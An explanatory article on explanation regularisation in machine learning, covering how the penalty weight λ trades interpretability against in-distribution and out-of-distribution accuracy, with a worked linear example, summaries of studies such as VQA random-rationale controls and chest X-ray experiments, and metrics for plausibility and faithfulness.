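# Interpretability and zero-shot out-of-distribution accuracy as regularisation strength varies

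## What is being traded, and what does the weight on the second loss control?

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Regularisation adds a second term to that loss so that training also favours some property other than getting the labels right. One common term keeps the parameters small. Others favour models whose explanations people can use, such as a photo classifier that bases its decisions on the part of the picture a person would point to.

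Increasing the weight on the second loss changes both the quality of the explanations and the model's accuracy. Accuracy can move in opposite directions on familiar data and on kinds of data that were absent from training.

### The combined loss

In its simplest form the training objective is

total loss = task loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The task loss measures wrong predictions. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The auxiliary loss measures how far the explanations fall short of what the designer wants. λ (lambda) is the regularisation strength, which some papers write as α or w.

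At λ = 0 the second term vanishes and training produces an ordinary classifier, which is the natural baseline. At very large λ the task loss becomes negligible, and *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports that the resulting model does no better than random guessing. This happens because the paper's auxiliary loss penalises a model for being sensitive to parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. A model that gives the same answer to every input avoids this penalty entirely without learning the task.

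Between these extremes λ works as an exchange rate. At the minimum of the total loss, shaving a little more off the auxiliary loss would cost λ times as much in task loss. A short argument shows what raising the rate must do. Suppose training finds the exact minimum at a lower weight λ₁, with task loss T₁ and auxiliary loss A₁, and again at a higher weight λ₂, with losses T₂ and A₂. Each solution is the best one at its own weight, so

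T₁ + λ₁A₁ ≤ T₂ + λ₁A₂ and T₂ + λ₂A₂ ≤ T₁ + λ₂A₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(A₂ − A₁) ≤ 0, so A₂ ≤ A₁. The first inequality then implies that T₂ ≥ T₁. Raising the weight therefore never increases the auxiliary loss or reduces the task loss.

This result follows from arithmetic, but it applies only to two losses on the training data, and it assumes exact minima, which neural network training does not guarantee. It implies nothing about accuracy on new data or about explanation quality under any measure other than the auxiliary loss, so both need to be tested by experiment.

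λ also has no absolute scale, so a value from one paper means little in another. Dividing the auxiliary loss by ten and multiplying λ by ten leaves training unchanged. Ross and colleagues used a weight of 1,000 in most of their experiments because it gave their two terms similar sizes. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, instead give the two losses weights that sum to one, so the ratio of the weights corresponds to λ. That ratio ranges from about 0.6 to about 500 among the models they singled out as good compromises.

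### A bird classifier that looks at the background

The Waterbirds dataset is a standard test case that helps explain the remaining terms. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land, in the training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model can therefore do very well on these images using only the background.

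An ordinary network trained on these images reached 97.3% average accuracy on test data with the same mix of backgrounds, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The first figure is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different source or with different correlations. Accuracy on the worst combination is one way to measure it, because the usual link between bird and background fails there.

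To find out what such a model relies on, researchers compute an attribution, a score for each input part (a pixel or a word) that estimates how much it contributed to the prediction. For images, the scores form a heatmap. A rationale is the set of input parts that a person marked as the reason for the label. For a bird photograph it might be a box drawn around the bird, and for a glowing film review the words "great movie". Explanation regularisation is training with an auxiliary loss that pushes attributions towards rationales. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses the combined loss above for text. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) uses the same combined loss for images. In one version, its auxiliary loss falls as a larger share of the positive attribution lands inside the box.

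A heatmap on the bird does not necessarily mean that the model now uses the bird. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider the right reasons, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should measure the two separately, because an explanation can have either without the other. For the classifier that relies on scenery, a heatmap concentrated on the water is faithful but implausible, and one concentrated on the bird is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who has to weigh a program's prediction that someone will reoffend.

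A loss that compares heatmaps with boxes rewards plausibility directly, but it improves faithfulness only if the model changes along with its heatmap. One check is to compare the guided attribution (the method used in the loss) with an unguided attribution (any other method, used only for checking). If both shift towards the bird, the case for a real change is stronger, though not conclusive. There is no agreed measure of faithfulness, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

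### Why accuracy counts twice

Suppose one model classifies by the background alone and another by the bird alone, and the second is right 90% of the time whatever the background. On data with the 95:5 mix (ID), the background model scores 95% and the bird model 90%. On data where each bird is equally likely to appear on either background (OOD), the background model drops to 50% while the bird model stays at 90%. A penalty that turned the first model into the second would lower ID accuracy by five points and raise OOD accuracy by forty. It would also make the heatmaps more plausible. Someone who measured only ID accuracy would conclude that making the model more interpretable had made it less accurate.

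The numbers are invented, but Rao and colleagues found both directions in practice. On PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs whose test images resemble the training images, they saw an overall trade-off between well-placed attributions and classification performance, although some guided models improved on both. Their explanation is that context still helps at test time on such data, so discouraging its use makes the task harder. They also tried Waterbirds-100, a harsher version of the bird dataset in which every training bird stands on its matching background (*AIM*, 2025). Guidance with boxes for 1% of the training images raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy, on a test set that breaks the link between bird and background, from 68.7% to 71.2%.

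Studies need to track at least ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and explanation quality, but they often leave one out. Joshi and colleagues note that earlier work on explanation regularisation mostly tested ID accuracy, with only small-scale checks on other data. The main curves in Resck and colleagues' paper likewise plot plausibility against ID accuracy.

Researchers usually study a method across weights with a sweep, training the same model at several values of λ, including λ = 0, and evaluating each result. The joint curve shows how explanation quality and OOD accuracy change together as λ varies. A model is excluded if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the remaining models form the Pareto front. The operating point is the value of λ, with its model, that someone chooses from this front. Rao and colleagues regard that choice as a matter of the end user's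 preferences, so they compare whole fronts instead of naming one best model.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In the first sense, "zero-shot" means that a model trained on one dataset is tested on another dataset for the same task, with no training, adaptation or tuning on the new data. Zero-shot OOD accuracy is the model's accuracy in this test. Joshi and colleagues test text classifiers this way. They train on one dataset, tune settings on its development split, and then measure performance on datasets from other sources. The rule against tuning also applies to λ, so a researcher who picks the λ that scores best on the target data has tuned on the target, even if the model's parameters were never trained on that data.

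The second meaning describes a kind of model. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned to match images with their captions. To classify a new image, it compares the image with a short text for each class name, such as "A photo of a" followed by the name, and picks the closest match. It needs no labelled examples of the task. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday objects, CLIP reached 76.2% without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. A zero-shot model is a pre-trained model used in this way, before fine-tuning, which is further training on data for a particular task. (Computer vision has an older usage too, in which the term refers to recognising categories of object that were absent from training.)

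Fine-tuning can make such a model less accurate on shifted data. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), training a new final layer on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 85.4%, but lowered its average accuracy over five shifted versions of the benchmark from 73.3% to 71.8%. Accuracy rose on one of the five, a new reproduction of the original test set, and fell on the other four, which include sketches and artistic renditions.

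Both meanings come up in experiments that fine-tune CLIP with an added penalty. The fine-tuned model is no longer a zero-shot model, but its accuracy on sketches that it never trained on is still zero-shot OOD accuracy. These experiments also have two baselines, the ordinary fine-tuned model (λ = 0) and the original CLIP, which is outside the sweep. On shifted data, a model trained with the penalty may be more accurate than the first but less accurate than the second. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the labels ID and OOD because the original model never trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is not "in distribution" for it in the usual sense. For CLIP, ID accuracy here means accuracy on the dataset used for fine-tuning.

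### The debate over accuracy and interpretability

Researchers have long disputed whether interpretable models are less accurate, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the question as contentious. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. The claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past crimes, where simple models often match complex ones. Rudin also objects that there are no data behind a diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), also finds no evidence of a general trade-off, but acknowledges that accuracy and sparsity almost always trade off, particularly in extremely small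 models.

Other studies do find that interpretable models perform worse, though often only modestly. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model reached an AUC of 0.917 against 0.900 for an interpretable one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a system for allocating donor kidneys that relied mostly on interpretable rules had an average decision cost 9.1% higher than a black box. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites an average accuracy gap below 5% across 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, and a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. These findings need not conflict, because interpretability has two opposing effects and either can be larger. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*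 (2020) explains that restricting the choice to interpretable models may exclude the best model, but can also make a good one easier to find from limited data.

Most of this argument is about ID accuracy. It also usually compares different types of model, such as a short list of rules and a neural network, whereas a sweep varies only the loss weight λ and keeps the type of model fixed. Resolving the argument either way would therefore not establish how OOD accuracy changes as λ rises.

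### From repair tool to dial

Explanation regularisation began as a way to repair models. The phrase "right for the right reasons" comes from Ross and colleagues, who added grey patches to the corners of images of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Penalising sensitivity to the patches raised test accuracy to about 96%, the network's level on digits without patches. The dataset was built so that better reasons and better accuracy under shift would go together.

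Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, later presented the weight as a way to choose a point on a trade-off curve between accuracy and interpretability. But Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, observed no trade-off with accuracy when they trained language models to explain their answers in words, though they took this as a sign that existing methods also struggle to learn from human explanations.

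Resck and colleagues looked explicitly for a trade-off by training text classifiers with a range of weights on the second loss and plotting the results. The loss of accuracy varied greatly between models, even on one hate-speech dataset with test data from the same source. DistilBERT, a small language model, lost 0.8 points of accuracy and gained 1.1 points on their measure of plausibility. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies lost 9.35 points of accuracy and gained 6.96 of plausibility. On a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, both kinds of model improved slightly on both measures.

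## Why would a penalty on explanations change accuracy on shifted data?

A penalty on explanations changes how much a model relies on each feature. Accuracy on shifted data depends on whether the features the model relies on still predict the label. A linear model with three features shows how the penalty can raise accuracy, lower it, or first raise and then lower it as the penalty gets stronger. The model's numbers are invented, but it is small enough to solve exactly.

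### A model with three features

The label y is +1 or −1. Each feature equals y plus its own independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise:

- Feature a has noise of variance 1, and annotators marked it as a reason for the label.
- Feature b has noise of variance 0.25, so it is the most reliable of the three in training. Annotators left it unmarked. Under shift it loses its link to y and only the noise remains.
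- Feature c has noise of variance 1. Annotators left it unmarked too, but it stays valid under shift.

In a bird photograph, a might be the bird inside the annotator's box, b the background, and c the part of a wing that extends outside the box.

The model predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features, with weights w_a, w_b and w_c. Training minimises the average squared difference between that sum and y, plus λ(w_b² + w_c²). In a linear model, the weight on a feature is also the sensitivity of the output to that feature, so this penalty is a simple version of Ross and colleagues' penalty on sensitivity.

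Write S for the sum of the three weights. The average squared error is (1 − S)² + w_a² + 0.25w_b² + w_c². At the minimum of the total loss its derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which gives

w_a = 1 − S, (0.25 + λ)w_b = 1 − S, (1 + λ)w_c = 1 − S.

The weights are therefore in the ratio 1 : 1/(0.25 + λ) : 1/(1 + λ). Only the ratio matters, because rescaling all three weights doesn't change the sign of the total.

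Accuracy is Φ(signal/noise), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The noise is √(w_a² + 0.25w_b² + w_c²) on both kinds of data. The signal is w_a + w_b + w_c in distribution and w_a + w_c under shift. A simple measure of plausibility is the share of the total weight that falls on a.

| λ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Share of weight on a | OOD accuracy if c does not exist | OOD accuracy if b does not exist |
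|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 79.3% | 0.17 | 67.3% | 92.1% |
| 0.75 | 98.0% | 89.5% | 0.39 | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| 1.2 | 96.9% | 89.7% | 0.47 | 82.8% | 90.7% |
| 3.75 | 92.2% | 88.0% | 0.68 | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| ∞ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

At λ = 0, the model gives b four times the weight of a or c, because b is the least noisy feature in training. Raising λ to 0.75 reduces b's weight from four times a's to the same as a's, while c's weight falls only from the same as a's to 0.57 times a's. OOD accuracy rises by 10.2 points, and ID accuracy falls by 1.3 points.

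OOD accuracy peaks near λ = 1.1. Beyond that point the model barely relies on b, so a stronger penalty mainly reduces its use of c, which would have helped. The final accuracy of 84.1% is still above the starting 79.3%, so comparing only λ = 0 with a very large λ would show a gain of about five points and miss the peak. The share of weight on a keeps rising past the peak, so explanations become more plausible while accuracy falls on both in-distribution and shifted data.

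The best OOD accuracy these features allow is 92.1%, which requires equal weights on a and c and none on b. Training with this penalty never reaches that accuracy, because it penalises b and c alike. If the annotators had marked c as well, the penalty would fall on b alone and OOD accuracy would rise towards 92.1%.

### Four shapes of curve

The last two columns of the table remove one unmarked feature at a time. If c does not exist, the penalty suppresses only a shortcut, and OOD accuracy only rises. If b does not exist, the penalty suppresses only useful evidence, and OOD accuracy only falls. Plain names for the possible shapes, as λ grows, are:

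- steady gain, where OOD accuracy rises over the whole range tested;
- plateau, where it barely changes over most of the range;
- rise then fall, where it peaks at an intermediate λ;
- steady loss, where it falls over the whole range.

The shape of the accuracy curve depends partly on which values of λ a researcher tries. Without c, OOD accuracy is within 0.2 points of its limit by λ = 3.75, so a sweep that started there would show only a plateau, not the steady gain at smaller values. A plateau can also occur because the penalty changed the heatmaps without changing how the model uses features.

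That last possibility does not arise in the linear model, where a small weight on b gives b little influence on the output for any input. A neural network can be insensitive to b at each training example and still respond to larger changes in b. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) argues from a theoretical analysis that penalties on sensitivity protect against changes in irrelevant features only if the model is also strongly smoothed, which may itself reduce accuracy.

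Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analysed another possible source of accuracy loss, using linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. In this setting, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature occurs equally often with every label. It can also make the model more dependent on other spurious features.

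### The rival explanation

The explanation so far is that the penalty uses rationales to determine which features to suppress, and OOD accuracy improves because some of those features are shortcuts. But almost any penalty discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and that alone might produce the gain.

In the three-feature model, this rival explanation can account for a large gain in OOD accuracy. Suppose the rationales are worthless because each training example has one of the three features marked at random. The penalty then applies to each weight on two thirds of the examples, so on average it is (2λ/3)(w_a² + w_b² + w_c²). This is ordinary L2 regularisation, which keeps all parameters small. As λ grows, the three weights become nearly equal. OOD accuracy rises from 79.3% towards 90.9%, while ID accuracy falls only to 97.7%.

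Random marks thus give higher OOD accuracy than correct ones, which reached 89.7% at best. They work because b started with too much weight, and an even penalty shrinks the largest weight most. The share of weight on a never exceeds a third, so the explanations stay poor. But if the marks were consistently wrong, with annotators always marking b, OOD accuracy would fall towards 50%.

A rise in OOD accuracy with the penalty strength λ is weak evidence that a model learned anything from the rationales. A better test is to keep the penalty but replace the rationales with irrelevant or random ones. Another is to compare the results with those from a well-tuned L2 penalty, which is an obvious check for fine-tuned CLIP models.

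### Random rationales in visual question answering

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers questions about images. The model can often guess the answer from the question alone, for instance by answering "yellow" whenever it is asked about the colour of a banana. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals such guessing because the usual answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets.

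HINT and SCR had raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points. These methods train a model to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the choice of regions mattered. They fine-tuned separate copies of the same base model with each method, using human-based cues, inverted importance scores or random scores, and averaged five runs of each version.

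| Cues used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human-based | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted, so irrelevant regions score highest | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of cue changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Within each method, the versions did not differ significantly from one another (all p-values at least 0.3), though every version differed clearly from the base model. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. Those trained on human cues agreed with the others on about 90% to 92% of test questions, compared with 84% to 86% for the base model.

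Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model forget which answers were common in training. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, which supports this. Forgetting common answers should also hurt accuracy on VQAv2, a related dataset whose usual answers stay the same at test time, and the human-cue versions scored 61.3% there, below the base model's 64.4%.

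One penalty uses no cues and pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. With λ = 1 and a fixed 1% of the training data, it gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2, level with the methods that use human annotation.

Models trained on the relevant regions were slightly better at using those regions than the other versions, but they were no more accurate. By the paper's measure, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended on a relevant region.

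This is strong evidence against the causal story for HINT and SCR on this test. It is weaker evidence about penalties on explanations in general, partly because a model gains little on this test by looking at the right region. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) sorted answers by whether the model had relied on the relevant part of the image. On VQA-CPv2, the same type of base model answered 36% of questions correctly without relying on that part and 14% correctly while relying on it. A penalty could therefore easily improve the model's use of the image without raising its accuracy.

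Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by keeping each question and changing the description of the image so that the right answer changed too. The base model's accuracy on these altered examples was 16%, and it rose to 64% after training on inputs that reliably included the relevant visual content. This shows that using the right evidence can greatly improve accuracy when the test requires it. However, the intervention corrected the inputs without changing the loss, so it does not show that an explanation penalty would have the same effect.

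### When human rationales beat random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) later ran the random-rationale control in *VisFIS* and got the opposite result. They combined four auxiliary losses. Two act on attributions, by penalising importance outside the marked regions and by aligning the model's importance scores with human ones. The other two change the input, and train the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone and to be unsure when it sees only the unmarked ones. Their tests also changed the usual answers between training and test data, and they selected models on data that resembled the training set.

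On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks for the relevant objects, OOD accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with correct rationales and fell to 33.3% with random ones. The direction was the same on two datasets of natural photographs. On GQA, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 34.9% with human rationales and fell to 29.9% with random ones. On VQA-HAT, it rose from 28.8% to 31.2% with human rationales and fell to 27.5% with random ones.

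General regularisation still accounted for part of the gain. Training on random subsets of each image, with no annotation, raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI to 39.1%, about a third of the full improvement. The losses behind HINT and SCR reached only 38.0% and 37.3% in the same comparison. The two studies are therefore compatible, because HINT and SCR gain little from human annotation and a different set of losses gains more.

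However, average plausibility correlated only weakly with accuracy across the models (about 0.14). The alignment loss alone raised OOD accuracy to 41.6%. It also raised the agreement between model and human importance scores, measured as a rank correlation multiplied by 100, from 28.8 in the ordinary model to 37.2. The full combination was more accurate still, but its agreement score was 22.7, below that of the ordinary model.

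Ying and colleagues found a clearer pattern among individual predictions. When an explanation was faithful, the chance of a correct answer rose with its plausibility, from roughly one in eight at the bottom of the scale to nine in ten at the top. Plausibility had essentially no relation to correctness when the explanation was unfaithful. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the causal account.

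### Better heatmaps without better generalisation

Medical images are a harder test because their shortcuts are not always in one place. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started by assuming that a model which generalises well will have attributions on the right anatomy. They first trained models on a synthetic task, telling one cross from two. A small box in a corner indicated the correct answer during training and the wrong answer in testing. Training with masks around the crosses moved attributions away from the box and improved generalisation, much as the causal explanation predicts.

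The pattern did not hold on chest X-rays. In the task of detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in training came from one hospital collection, and 90% of those in testing came from another. The pneumonia detection task had the same reversal between two camera positions. Each method was trained with ten random seeds, and the overlap between the most important pixels and the mask was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy is given as AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

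| Training method | Heart: AUC under shift | Heart: overlap under shift | Heart: AUC, no shift | Pneumonia: AUC under shift | Pneumonia: overlap under shift | Pneumonia: AUC, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
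| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The method in the second row trains on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the full image and to the shuffled version. The last two methods directly penalise sensitivity to pixels outside the mask, and the final one is the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

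On the heart task, GradMask improved both accuracy under shift and overlap with the mask, though its AUC gain of 0.04 was about the size of the variation between seeds. Shuffling the background produced a larger gain with slightly less overlap. Accuracy and overlap diverged more on the pneumonia task, where ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap stayed near 0.1. GradMask had the best overlap on that task, but its AUC was no better than chance.

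Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to one part of the image. If two hospitals' machines produce different contrast or texture, the difference also appears inside the lungs, so a mask around the lungs does not exclude it. In the three-feature model, this means the marked feature itself becomes unreliable under shift, so putting more weight on the marked region does not protect accuracy.

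The results in the no-shift columns fit the linear model better. The penalty had no shortcut to remove there, and no mask method gave a meaningful improvement. Some did much worse, notably ActDiff. The validation data had the same reversed correlation as the test data, so the study tuned λ on the kind of shift the models would face, and its results are not strictly zero-shot OOD. The study also reports only one tuned λ per method, so it doesn't show the shape of the curve as λ varies.

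### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work narrows down when the content of a rationale matters, but does not settle the question. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes an image classifier that learns masks and trains its attributions to match them. One control used the brightness of each pixel as the target instead, which contains no human judgement about relevance. This control improved on training without guidance, but the learned masks did better, so both explanations seem partly right here.

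If rationales help because of the information they contain, more informative ones should help more. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested this across several tasks and four types of language model, using text classifiers trained with an extra loss to direct their attention to words marked as rationales. Each set of rationales was scored by how well a model could predict the label from the marked words alone. Higher scores did not predict larger gains from the extra loss. Training with rationales sometimes improved accuracy on new topics, but this varied by task and model. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) found that greater reliance on marked words does not seem to explain such gains either.

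The clearest recent support for the causal account comes from robotics. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded where people looked while steering a robot arm by camera, then trained the robot's control model to attend to the same places. Over six tasks, average success was 59.5% without the penalty, 73.5% at λ = 0.001, 58.0% at 0.01 and 38.0% at 10. Success rose and then fell, although with so few values the true peak could lie anywhere below 0.01.

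Success also depended on the attention target. It was 73.5% with real gaze, 67.2% when a saliency program predicted where a person would look, 55.5% when the target was the centre of the image, and 49.5% when it was spread evenly. The last two are below the 59.5% of the model with no penalty, so not every target helped. The saliency program produced more than half of the gain from real gaze without any gaze recorded from the operators.

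Each success rate mixes familiar scenes with altered ones, in which objects had moved or new distractors had appeared. Across all 18 tasks, real gaze added 11 points in familiar scenes and 10 in altered ones. If the penalty worked mainly by removing shortcuts that break under shift, the gain would probably be larger in altered scenes. It more likely improves attention to small objects and contact points, which helps in both kinds of scene. The study reports success rates but no attention scores at each λ, so it doesn't show how interpretability and accuracy vary together.

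In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran the most controlled test of shortcuts. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images and was random in the shifted test. They trained models at five nonzero values of λ between 0.05 and 1, using the same four kinds of loss as Ying and colleagues.

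Losses that act on attributions increased the average share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy on shifted data by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone, with the background blanked out, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but changed the heatmaps less. These accuracy gains may be overestimates, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each λ by its accuracy on the same shifted test data.

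The differences between shortcuts support part of the causal explanation. Blanking out the background worked best against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, which it removes. It worked less well against the tint, which also covers the clothing. When the training data contained no shortcut, no method produced a notable gain. Tests on images with only the clothing or only the shortcut showed that the models had changed what they relied on, most clearly after training with blanked backgrounds.

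The rationales in this experiment therefore contained useful information, but the model learned little of it from penalties on attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues leave training with deliberately uninformative rationales to future work, so it is unknown how much of even the 1.6 points depended on the rationales being correct.

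## How is explanation quality measured once it is also a training target?

When plausibility rises as regularisation strength varies, the score alone doesn't show whether the model changed or only its heatmaps did. Telling these apart requires measures that the training did not target, including some that test the model's behaviour directly.

### Agreement with human rationales

For text, the usual measures of plausibility rank the words by attribution and compare the ranking with the words a person marked. One is AUC, the same statistic that the chest X-ray study used for classification, applied here to words:

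AUC = (pairs in which the marked word scores higher) / (marked words × unmarked words)

For example, an annotator might mark "great" and "movie" in the review "What a great movie overall", and the attributions might be 0.40 for "great", 0.25 for "overall", 0.20 for "what", 0.10 for "movie" and 0.05 for "a". "Great" scores higher than all three unmarked words, and "movie" scores higher than only "a". The marked word therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs of marked and unmarked words, so AUC is 0.67, somewhat better than chance (0.5).

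Average precision puts more weight on the top of the ranking. If there are m marked words and the i-th of them appears at rank kᵢ, then

average precision = (1/m) × Σ i/kᵢ

Here the marked words are at ranks 1 and 4, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

Ferreira and colleagues report both AUC and average precision because AUC can look too good when the rationale is a small part of the text. Suppose a review has 102 words, and the two marked as the rationale rank 11th and 12th by score. Each outscores 90 of the 100 unmarked words, so AUC is 0.90. But neither is among the ten highest-scoring words, and average precision is only 0.13.

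The baseline for average precision also varies, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of words that are marked. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, reports a closely related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random rankings scored 0.594 on short commonsense questions and 0.014 on full-length medical articles, so a score of 0.5 would be worse than random on the questions but far better than random on the articles.

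### Location in an image

For images, the energy pointing game measures how much of the positive attribution falls inside the annotator's box:

energy score = (positive attribution inside the box) / (positive attribution in the whole image)

Suppose an image has four patches and the box covers two of them. The attributions are 0.5 and 0.3 inside the box, and 0.2 and −0.3 outside. The energy score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, which is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. The negative value has no effect, so a model could treat the background as strong evidence against a class without lowering its score. A uniform heatmap scores the share of the image that the box covers, so a high score is easy to get when the box is large.

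*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced this measure as an extension of the original pointing game, which checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel is inside the box. When the auxiliary loss trains the model to increase the extended score, as in one version that Rao and colleagues tested, the score no longer measures the result independently.

Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the heatmap into a yes-or-no mask by keeping the patches above a threshold:

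IoU = (patches in both the mask and the box) / (patches in either)

In the same example, a threshold of 0.4 keeps one patch and gives an IoU of 1/2. A threshold of 0.25 keeps both patches in the box and gives an IoU of 1, while 0.1 keeps three patches and gives 2/3. Rao and colleagues choose the threshold on held-out data. In a sweep over λ, it makes sense to choose the threshold once, because changing it at each λ could change the score even if the heatmaps stayed the same.

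### Deletion tests

The measures so far cover only plausibility. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete words and record the change in the probability of the predicted class:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

The highlighted words are the ones with the highest attributions, whether or not a person marked them. In the example above, the top two are "great" and "overall". Suppose the model gives the positive class a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.35 without those two words and 0.85 on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers, including Resck and colleagues', reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. To avoid relying on one cut-off, DeYoung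 and colleagues also average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

Both measures depend on how confident the model is, which is a problem if λ affects confidence. Suppose one model's confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.5 when its highlighted words are deleted, another's drops from 0.7 to 0.5, and both models give 0.5 on an empty text. Their comprehensiveness scores are 0.4 and 0.2, although in both cases deleting the highlighted words lowers confidence as much as deleting the whole text. Ferreira and colleagues correct for this by dividing comprehensiveness by the drop from deleting the whole text, which gives 1 for both models.

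Kamp and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to each set of human rationales, where it instead measures how much the model needs the words that people left unmarked. When the models received only the marked words, the confidence of BERT, a widely used language model, tended to fall, while that of its newer relative ModernBERT tended to rise. The researchers conclude that sufficiency mostly reflects the influence of the surrounding context and is informative only for comparisons.

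### Why the measures disagree

DeYoung and colleagues compared several attribution methods on the same trained classifiers, so any differences came from the explanations. One method was attention, the weights a model gives to each word when it combines them. Another was LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. On film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with human rationales (0.417 against 0.280) but had lower comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187). On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME did better on both measures. Comprehensiveness is also measured by deleting words, so it may favour LIME.

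Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also conflict. Suppose a review contains two phrases, and either one alone is enough to produce the model's prediction. An explanation that highlights only one has a sufficiency of zero, which is ideal, and a comprehensiveness of zero, which is what an irrelevant phrase would be expected to score.

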